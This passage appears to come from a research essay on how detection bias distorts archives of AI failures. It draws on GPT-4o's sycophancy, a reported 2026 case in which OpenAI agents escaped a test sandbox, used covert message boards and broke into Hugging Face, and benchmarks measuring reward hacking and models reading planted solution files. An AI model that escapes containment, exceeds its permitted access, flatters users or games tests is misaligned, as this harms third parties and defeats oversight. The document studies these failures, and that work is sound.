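Hard prompts are also better than a random sample for checking a patch. If a developer has just fixed a failure that occurs five times in 100,000 turns, a random sample of 100,000 turns would contain about five cases before the fix and ideally none after it. Rerunning a few hundred prompts that used to cause the failure shows much more clearly whether the patch works on those prompts, but not whether the failure can still occur in other ways.

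Some evidence suggests that building tests from incidents improves safety. When OpenAI improved its long-running model's results on such tests, the model also behaved more safely in production. OpenAI had also added other safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

A small set of hard prompts needs careful checking, because a few bad items can change the score. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor result on one set to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

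OpenAI reported results from both Challenging Prompts and simulated traffic for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The two could eventually be combined. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct the estimates for the oversampling.

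## How detection decides which failures get studied

OpenAI had both its collected failures and a random sample, so it could compare them. Most researchers have only the failures that some detector caught. The resulting distortion, selection by detection, can make a patch look much more effective than it was.

### The arithmetic of a selected archive

Suppose failures come in several types. Type k makes up a share p_k of all failures, and detectors catch each case of it with probability d_k. Its share of the archive is then

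share of type k in the archive = p_k d_k / Σ p_j d_j

The sum runs over all types and equals the share of all failures that detectors catch.

In the following invented example, 1,000 failures occur in a month. The developer then releases a patch that stops 90% of type A failures and changes nothing else. Traffic is the same the next month.

| Type | Share caught | Failures before | Records before | Failures after | Records after |
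|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 20% | 300 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| C | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 460 | 550 | 100 |

Type A makes up 50% of the failures in the first month but 87% of the records. After the patch, records fall by 78%, from 460 to 100, while failures fall by only 45%. The records accurately reflect the 90% fall in type A failures, but the fall in total records overstates the fall in failures overall.

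Collecting more records wouldn't correct the proportions. Ten times as much traffic would produce 4,600 records in the first month, and 87% of them would still be type A. A low detection rate doesn't distort the proportions if it is the same for every type. If detectors caught 10% of everything, the archive would hold only 100 records, but half would be type A, which matches its true share of failures.

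The patch also makes the archive less complete. The share of all failures that detectors caught fell from 46% in the first month to 18% in the second, because the patch removed mostly failures that the detectors were good at catching.

A change in the detector alone can create a trend. If the developer had improved detection of type B from 20% to 60% and released no patch, the archive would have grown from 460 records to 580 with no increase in failures.

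A researcher who knows the detection rates can partly correct the counts by dividing each one by its rate. That gives 400/0.8 = 500 for type A and 60/0.2 = 300 for type B. For type C, the count and the rate are both zero, so the result is undefined. In practice, researchers rarely know the rates, which depend on more than a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier flags 80% of cases, reviewers recognise half of those as failures, and the company releases half of what the reviewers confirm, only 20% of the cases reach a researcher.

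The formula also treats all cases of one type as equally easy to catch, which they rarely are. The 400 recorded cases of type A are probably the more blatant ones.

### A failure that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI's release checks had no test for sycophancy, so it was close to being a type C failure for them. OpenAI later explained that the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts), including most of those on behaviour.

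OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But people tend to like being flattered, so the test was more likely to favor the sycophantic version than to reveal the problem. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI suspects made the model sycophantic in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

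That left OpenAI's expert testers to detect the problem. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't explicitly included it in their hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on its good test results instead.

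The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even haphazard public complaints could reveal a problem quickly. It probably helped that the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery might have pleased users without drawing much comment.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. This should improve detection, but it also means that the number of cases found by release checks can't show whether sycophancy has become more common since early 2025, because the earlier checks didn't test for it.

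### Alarms that nobody connected

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time OpenAI's detectors did raise alarms. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and also saw forbidden internet access.
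- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, a second alert followed the failure of an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
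- On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a third alert led OpenAI back to the same evaluation, but nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and got in touch again.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

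Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They also show how little an alert may reveal about the failure behind it. On 15 July, someone searching OpenAI's incident records could have found a network alert, an outage and a compromised internal server, but none of these records would have shown that agents were attacking another company. Responders had noticed the agents' message board in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or why the agents' communication mattered.

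Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past training and evaluation runs and found earlier cases of the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. OpenAI could use these old runs as failure records only because it had kept them, including the ones that hadn't set off an alarm.

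The investigation also produced evidence about causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the evaluation, ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason more. OpenAI concludes that persistence on tasks that may have been impossible was an important part of the explanation.

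OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure it shouldn't touch while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. The company also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results are useful, but they concern the incident that prompted the work and don't show how well the same safeguards would handle a failure nobody has analysed yet.

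The independent review, a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, has a narrower scope. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after the first two alerts and ends before the third. It covers the attack well, but researchers who want to know why detection took so long have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

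### What bug-fix datasets leave out

No one can calculate a detection rate in either case, because there is no complete list of failures to compare with the detected ones. Software engineering comes closer to having such a list. Researchers there have long built datasets from repaired bugs to study why bugs occur and to train programs that predict where the next ones will be. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) counts 151 datasets of software defects, including SWE-bench, a common test of how well language models can do programming work.

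Many projects keep a bug tracker, which lists reported bugs, and a separate version history, which stores every change to the code. A programmer who fixes a bug may mention its number in the note attached to the change. Researchers search the notes for these numbers to find out which code was faulty. If the programmer doesn't mention the number, nobody can easily tell which bug the change fixed, so researchers leave the fix out of the dataset.

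In *Fair and Balanced?* (2009), Bird, Bachmann and colleagues tested whether the linked bugs were typical of all fixed bugs, which they could do because the tracker lists fixed bugs whether or not anyone linked them. They also read 1,500 randomly chosen notes in which their search had found no link, and found that it had missed a link in only six. Almost all the missing links were therefore missing because programmers had left them out of their notes.

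The table shows the findings from six open-source projects. Experience is the number of bugs a person had already closed when they marked a given bug as fixed.

| Project | Fixed bugs | Linked | Median experience, all fixed bugs | Median experience, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 31% | 188 | 457 |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 39% | 179 | 218 |
| Netbeans | 68,299 | 55% | 227 | 277 |
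| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 8% | 149 | 219 |
| Apache | 1,383 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 31% | 114 | 89 |

In the four largest projects, the people who closed linked bugs were more experienced than those who closed unlinked ones, and the difference was too large to be chance. A researcher who had only the linked bugs might conclude that experienced programmers make more mistakes, when they may just be more careful about recording their fixes.

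Bird and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that programmers documented serious bugs least carefully. In Apache, 63% of fixed minor bugs were linked to the commit that fixed them, compared with 15% of "blockers", which make a function unusable and have no workaround. If the two kinds had been equally common, the dataset would have contained about four minor bugs for every blocker. Eclipse and Gnome showed the same tendency. A program trained on these data would learn more about minor bugs than about serious ones.

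Some other suspicions turned out to be wrong. For example, the researchers found no sign that programmers were less likely to link bugs closed shortly before a release, when they were presumably in a hurry.

AspectJ showed no bias in anything the researchers measured. Three people had closed 81% of its fixed bugs, and each had linked between 20% and 30% of theirs. This low detection rate did little harm because it hardly varied from person to person.

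Better record-keeping may not be enough to remove the bias. In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010), Nguyen, Adams and Hassan found biases even in a commercial project with nearly ideal records. They suspect that the development process causes these biases, rather than the methods researchers use to match fixes with bugs.

Bird and colleagues could compare bugs only on what the tracker recorded, such as severity. They couldn't test whether the unlinked fixes were in different parts of the code, because they didn't know which changes those fixes were. Researchers who use AI failure archives usually can't compare recorded failures with unnoticed ones on anything, because even a complete conversation log doesn't mark the failures that nobody noticed.

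### Four errors, and which claims survive them

An archive can lack a whole type of failure, as the invented archive lacks type C. Researchers can still use it to show that some other failure exists, since one well-documented case is enough. The gap also matters little when they study how a recorded failure works, provided they limit their conclusions to that failure. But they can't claim to have covered every type of failure. OpenAI says in its incident report that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. That may well be true, but the same report describes ways of gaming training tasks that OpenAI discovered only during the investigation, so the share of all reward hacks it has patched remains unknown.

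Even when the data include every type of failure, the frequencies can be wrong, because they depend on how much a product is used as well as on the detector. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) compared software packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and found that a package's popularity limits how many defects people report in it. A little-used package may look reliable because few people have had the chance to report defects. An AI product with few users could look safe for the same reason.

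Wrong frequencies affect estimates of prevalence and rankings of the most common problems, but not claims that a failure exists or how it works. A trend within one type can still be correct if detection and the amount of use stay the same, as with the 90% fall in type A. Those conditions aren't enough for a trend in the total, because a patch changes the mix of types even when the detector stays the same.

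Labels cause a different kind of error, since an archive usually inherits its definition of failure from the detector that produced it. Both people and programs mislabel records. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 reports from five projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests. As a result, 39% of the files that researchers would have marked as defective had never had a bug. Unflagged records can be mislabeled too, as METR found with the transcripts it had presumed benign in MALT.

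Inherited labels are most harmful when someone uses them to judge a new detector. Suppose a researcher takes the month of traffic from the invented example and treats everything the old detector didn't flag as harmless. She then tests a new detector that flags all 1,000 failures and nothing else. Under her labels, 540 of those flags count as false alarms, so only 46% appear correct, while an exact copy of the old detector would get a perfect score.

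Once someone has read a case and confirmed the failure, this error doesn't undermine the claim that such failures exist. A study of how the failures happen needs labels from a source independent of the detector, because otherwise it may describe what triggers the detector instead of what makes the model fail. The probes that learned to recognise alarming words had a similar problem.

Finally, the patch can put the records out of date. In the invented example, 360 of the 460 records from the first month describe failures that no longer happen. If the developer used those records as a benchmark, the patched model would fail on 100 of them, or 22%, even though 55% of the original failures would still occur in use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts on non-violent wrongdoing may have gone out of date in this way.

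Users whose old jailbreak is blocked by the patch may also find another that no detector recognises. If half of the 450 failures the patch prevents come back this way, as type C, the true total is 775, but the archive still has 100 records.

An outdated record is still good evidence that the old model failed. Researchers can also use it to study how the failure worked if they can still run the unpatched model. To learn how the current model behaves, they have to try the same input on it.

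### Are biased data better than none?

People usually defend failure archives by saying that the alternative is to have no data. This is clearly right for some purposes that don't require a representative sample. *Rapid Response* needed only one caught jailbreak to build a defence against similar attacks, and OpenAI learned a good deal about the effects of impossible tasks from one badly contained group of agents.

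Bird and colleagues tested how the bugs a program learns from affect its predictions. They used BugCache, which keeps a changing list of the places in the code likely to contain bugs. When it learned from all the linked bugs in one Eclipse dataset, it predicted about 90% of them at every level of severity. When it learned only from minor bugs, it predicted minor bugs better than serious ones, and learning only from critical bugs had the opposite effect. Similarly, when it learned only from bugs closed by experienced people, it was poor at predicting those closed by inexperienced people, and vice versa.

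Bird and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the bias in this experiment. The effect was weaker with a milder imbalance, in which BugCache learned from bugs of every severity but from more of the serious ones. They also had to test BugCache on linked bugs, the only ones they could locate, so they couldn't measure how well it did on the bugs missing from the dataset.

*The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (Herraiz, 2012) reported preliminary results in which bias made a negligible difference when a model only had to predict whether code had a bug. Unbiased datasets did better because they were larger. Herraiz continued this work with Rahman, Posnett and colleagues in *Sample size vs. bias in defect prediction* (2013). These results are compatible with the finding that BugCache did better at minor bugs than at critical ones. A small dataset can make predictions worse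 in general, but its size alone wouldn't cause that difference. Herraiz measured overall performance, which can be high even when a model does poorly on a rare and serious type of bug.

Researchers disagree about wrong labels too. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) consider them a severe threat to the validity of bug prediction research. Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabelled reports did not reduce the precision of bug predictors, and concluded that researchers could rely on predictions from models trained on noisy data. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, so it doesn't count the bugs a model misses, which are the main concern when the data come from a detector that overlooks some kinds of bugs.

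A biased archive is less of a problem if the missing failures resemble the recorded ones. BugCache's results were less skewed when it learned from bugs of normal severity, and Bird and colleagues suspect this is because such bugs often occur in the same places as bugs of other severities. Similarly, if unrecorded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness as recorded ones, a biased archive will be good enough to train a defence. Ball and colleagues' shared component gives some reason to hope that they do, but the poor results of Kirch and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar attack methods give reason to doubt it.

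Biased data can also lead to good decisions at first and poor ones later. Suppose the developer in the invented example always patches the type with the most records, and each patch removes 90% of the failures it targets. The first patch goes to type A, which actually is the most common. That leaves 40 records of A and 60 of B, so the second patch goes to type B, which is again the right choice. So far, relying on the archive has worked much better than guessing would have.

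After the second patch, 50 failures of type A remain, 30 of type B and 200 of type C. The archive has 40 records of A, 6 of B and none of C. It has shrunk by 90% since the start, from 460 records to 46, while failures have fallen by 72%. The developer now patches type A again and prevents 45 failures. Someone who knew that all three types existed and picked one at random to patch would prevent 84 on average. A developer with no records wouldn't have known about type C either, but the shrinking archive gives this developer a reason to stop looking when 71% of the remaining failures are of a type that the detectors never catch.

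## Measuring the failures that the records miss

A shrinking archive can mean that failures have become rare, or that the detectors miss the ones that remain. The most direct way to find out which is to read conversations that no detector flagged.

### Reading unflagged traffic

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations and use the share of failures in it to estimate the share in all unflagged traffic.

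Suppose the 1,000 failures in the invented example occurred in a million conversations. The detectors caught 460 and missed 540, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about five. A developer whose reviewers found five would estimate that the detectors had missed about 500 failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 160 to 1,170. The interval is wide, but even its low end would mean that the detectors had missed a quarter of all failures. About two of the five would be type C, which the archive doesn't contain.

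Often the sample will contain no failures. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance that n independent conversations include none is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a sample with no failures puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, with 95% confidence. After a sample of 10,000 with no failures, there could still be as many as 300 failures in every million conversations. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no failures, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per conversation.

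The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A developer can measure the share they recognise by secretly adding known failures to the review queue. Someone should also check every case the reviewers report, because if they wrongly mark even one harmless conversation in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber the real failures in this sample by two to one. Using a language model as the reviewer makes large samples practical, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations, but the audit then misses the kinds of failure that the model can't recognise.

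Developers can find more failures for the same effort by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily. Suppose 400 of the 540 missed failures are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest classifier scores. Reviewers who read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 900,000 would find about 20 failures in the first group and perhaps one in the second. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count each failure in the first group as 20 and each one in the second as 180. However, a single failure found in the second group changes the estimated total a lot, and failures unlike those the classifier was trained to detect will mostly be in that group.

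A result of zero failures means little without the sample size. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't establish that the count was zero unless the developer also gives the total and explains the rounding. It also found that developers counted in different units. Anthropic's total, for example, was a number of tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, so it can't be used directly in a formula for independent trials.

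### Checking whether a patch helped

Showing that a patch has reduced a rare failure takes more data than setting an upper bound on the failure's rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely a clean result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a failure used to occur in one prompt in 1,000, and the developer hopes a patch has halved that rate. A test of 520 prompts would find no failures 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the new one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, so a clean test is only slight evidence that the patch worked.

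The number of prompts needed to bring this ratio down to τ is approximately

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

where p is the old rate and r is the new rate divided by the old one. To get a ratio of 0.1 when checking for a halving, a developer needs 458 clean prompts if the old rate was one in 100, but about 4,600 if it was one in 1,000.

Kaur notes that a more discriminating test can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. If a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer rarely knows the real ones for a failure nobody has seen. A campaign that succeeds almost as often against safe models as against unsafe ones is much less informative, even if its attack success rate is high.

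### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of failures to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains, researchers can treat two disease registers as the two catches.

Suppose one detector catches 200 failures, another catches 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second detector caught 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all failures, its 150 imply a total of 500:

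N = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists contain 290 different failures, so neither detector caught the other 210.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for this method. A case's appearance in one source must not affect its chance of appearing in the other, researchers must correctly match cases across the two sources, every case must be equally likely to appear in a given source, and the population must not change between the two samples. For AI failures, the last condition means running both detectors on the same traffic.

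The detectors are unlikely to be independent. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will both catch the blatant cases and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a second detector in the invented example, like the first, catches 80% of type A, 20% of type B and none of type C. Even if chance alone decides which cases of each type they catch, the results are as follows.

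| Type | True failures | Caught by each | Caught by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 320 | 500 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 12 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| All together | 1,000 | 460 | 332 | 637 |

The combined estimate puts the number of failures missed by both detectors at 49, but the actual number is 412. Estimating each type separately gives the right totals for A and B, but only because cases within a type are equally easy to catch in this example. The number of type C failures can't be recovered, because the estimate would be the same whether there were 200 or 20,000.

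Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database are often the ones who notify the other registers, so a case recorded in one is more likely to appear in the others. It recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can test whether they depend on each other. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers merged two closely linked official registers and compared the result with church records.

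The estimate can also be too high if one detector mainly catches blatant failures and the other mainly catches subtle ones, because they will rarely catch the same failure. Overlooking matches between their records has the same effect. In the first example, missing 15 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 667.

Small counts make the method very unstable. METR's two searches for reward hacking by Claude 3.5 Sonnet found three and four cases, with two in common, which gives an estimated total of six. If they had only one in common, the estimate would have been 12.

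A random audit makes a good second detector if it includes flagged traffic, because random sampling doesn't favour obvious failures. If reviewers find 20 failures in a random sample and the first detector had flagged nine of them, that detector probably catches about 45% of failures. An archive of 460 failures would then imply a total of about 1,020. The obstacle is again the reviewers' workload, since at one failure per 1,000 conversations they would have to read about 20,000 conversations to find 20 failures.

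### Kinds of failure seen only once

A developer may care more about whether users will meet a new kind of failure than about how many failures are missing from the records. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this probability for software from the number of defects that users have reported exactly once. If s defects appear exactly once among n reports, the chance that the next report concerns an unseen defect is about s/n. So if 23 kinds of failure appear only once in 460 reports, the chance is about 5%.

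If many defects in a sample of reports appear only once, the sample has probably missed others. The chance that the next report reveals a new defect can therefore be estimated as s/n, the number of defects reported exactly once divided by the number of reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. When they simulated 25 reports of 20 equally common defects, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulations, so a developer shouldn't treat a single estimate as a guaranteed upper bound.

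The method needs one record per encounter, so it fails on an archive with the duplicates removed. It also describes the next report rather than the next failure, so a kind of failure that users never notice adds nothing to s. There was a real danger that users would not notice sycophancy.

### Putting limits on what went unreported

Researchers without a second detector or unflagged traffic to read can assume that some share of cases is missing and calculate the best and worst possibilities. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose this for AI incident databases, using a method from the economist Charles Manski. They leave applying it to real data for later work.

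Suppose 60% of reported failures in highly automated systems caused harm, compared with 20% in systems where people approve each decision. If a share ρ of all failures went unreported, the true harm rate lies between two extremes. Either none of the unreported failures caused harm or all of them did:

y(1 − ρ) ≤ true rate ≤ y(1 − ρ) + ρ

where y is the rate among reported failures. The table applies this to both groups.

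| Share unreported | Highly automated | People approve | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 20% | 48–68% | 16–36% | 12 to 52 |
| 50% | 30–80% | 10–60% | −30 to 70 |

If 20% of cases go unreported, automation is still associated with more harm, whatever the missing cases contain. Once the unreported share passes about 29%, the data can't show which group is worse without further assumptions.

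Public databases probably miss a large share of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass, from being detectable to fitting the database's definitions. If 70% of incidents passed each stage, only 12% would pass all six, and the share of all incidents that involve highly automated systems could be anywhere from 7% to 95%. Bounds this wide are more useful for showing that a conclusion is fragile than for estimating a rate.

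The share of failures missing from the records also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine may attract less coverage. A researcher who wants to bound a trend therefore has to choose a range for the missing share in each year.

Srivastava and Sah also propose the E-value, because highly automated systems may do more harm for a reason other than automation, such as having careless owners. For a risk ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). In the invented example, RR is 60/20 = 3 and the E-value is about 5.4. Carelessness could explain the whole difference only if it were linked to both automation and harm by risk ratios of at least about 5.4. This makes one alternative explanation less plausible, but it doesn't correct for unreported cases.

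Their strongest practical proposal is to log near misses, meaning failures caught before they took effect. In their example, a lender's AI makes errors in 3% of 1,000 monthly applications, or 30 a month. If 85% of the errors go through, there are about 25 incidents a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, there are four or five. The model fails equally often in both cases, but anyone who saw only the incidents might conclude that it had improved. The same mistake is easy to make after a developer adds a monitor that halts agents. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses, while practice in AI is much less standardised.

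### Planting flaws where every exploit leaves a trace

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about how many failures occurred by creating the opportunities for failure themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds exploitable flaws to text games such as Wordle and Battleship, along with a program that records when a model uses one. The flaws include a file containing the answer, a bug in the game's rules, and files that let a player read or alter its opponent's instructions.

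Twelve models playing three games used a planted flaw in 17.2% of runs, averaged over the kinds of flaw. The rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8% of runs but altered an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. GPT-5.4 mini exploited bugs in 40% of runs and never used any of the other flaws, so it would not have cheated in a test without bugs. Models also cheated more on harder games. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, models that cheated once almost always cheated again.

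*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each task has an extra folder containing the correct solution and the tests that score the agent's work. A program logs every access to those files. Five models each attempted every task under five sets of instructions, which produced 2,225 traces. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the model opened the planted files.

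| Model | No warning | Told not to exploit flaws | Told there may be a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

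The second column of figures is the most realistic because a developer can always tell an agent not to cheat but can't describe a flaw that nobody has found. Telling the agent not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models but failed on Gemini.

The log proves that a model opened a file, but not that it cheated. A note in the folder explains what the files are for, but its published text doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them. The figures from runs with an explicit prohibition are easier to interpret.

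Planted flaws are also useful for testing monitors. If a monitor reads the traces and flags 75% of the runs in which a model opened the planted files, that 75% is one of the detection rates the selection formula requires. Researchers can't measure false alarms as reliably, because a run in which the model didn't open those files may contain some other hack.

However, the detection rate applies only to that kind of flaw. The researchers also tested four of the models on EvilGenie and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

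A planted flaw also can't show how common flaws are in real tasks, since the researchers put one in every task. It also isn't a good stand-in for flaws that take ingenuity to find. In half of the runs where a model was given a general warning and opened the files, it first opened them in the first quarter of the run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to work much harder, and they found flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

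### Searching training environments for flaws

Researchers can find existing flaws in a scorer by attacking it before any model trains on it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model tried to write wrong solutions that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The audit ran each passing solution and the reference solution on extra inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

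Claude Sonnet 4 found hackable flaws in 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in an average of 57.8% of the same tasks. An audit's result is therefore a lower limit that depends on the attacker. It also depends on the definition of a flaw, since a solution can differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on cases that the task description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

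Checking the exploits was essential. Both attackers had seen part of the reference solution so that they knew what to avoid. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see it, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Repairs also needed checking. In one test, a language-model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running those tests confirmed only one repair.

The audit also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case in the task description. One reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. When a second reviewer checked the solutions, both judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. One wrong solution recognised the random numbers that the tests would use and looked up the answers in a table. Because the scorer had approved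 the wrong solutions, the model was trained on them as if they were correct, even without any detector missing a failure.

Different search methods find different flaws here too. A red-team agent failed to cheat on any of 61 scientific tasks. By the 3/n rule, an attacker of the same strength might still succeed on about 5% of similar tasks. The auditors then corrupted correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways and submitted them to the scorers. Five scorers accepted clearly wrong results. The agent had tried and failed to cheat four of these scorers, so an audit that relied on the agent alone would have approved those four.

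### What developers would have to keep

Some of these methods failed for lack of ordinary record-keeping. In one part of the training audit, two of the four tasks with a passing exploit remained undecided because the system had stored only excerpts of the exploit files. In another, a later run had overwritten the exploit file, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the repair process targeted were not the ones the auditors had verified. Saving each case in full under a permanent identifier would have prevented both problems.

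Capture-recapture also needs a shared identifier, so that researchers can tell when two detectors have caught the same conversation. Both detectors must also examine all the traffic, which doesn't happen in many products because once an input classifier blocks a prompt, there is no answer for an output classifier to check. The two then appear never to catch the same conversation. A developer can fix this for detectors that read the same text by running both on every conversation and recording both results, even when one result is enough to block it.

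Privacy rules limit how far outsiders can check the matching. In the study of homeless deaths, strict anonymity rules in one database made the matches almost impossible to assess. AI companies can match records internally, but two companies that remove user and conversation identifiers before sharing their archives can't tell whether the same attacker appears in both.

Random audits need unflagged conversations, which companies often delete within weeks. Reviewers can read them before deletion and keep only the verdicts, the sample size, the sampling rule and the total traffic. The audit can't cover conversations from users who have opted out of review.

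Besides privacy, companies have security reasons to withhold some of this information. Attackers could use a table of detection rates by type of attack to find the methods that go unnoticed, so the detailed figures may have to go to trusted auditors only. Legal disclosure fills little of the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and had to exclude companies that don't file there. OpenAI was one of them, although the study linked it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.
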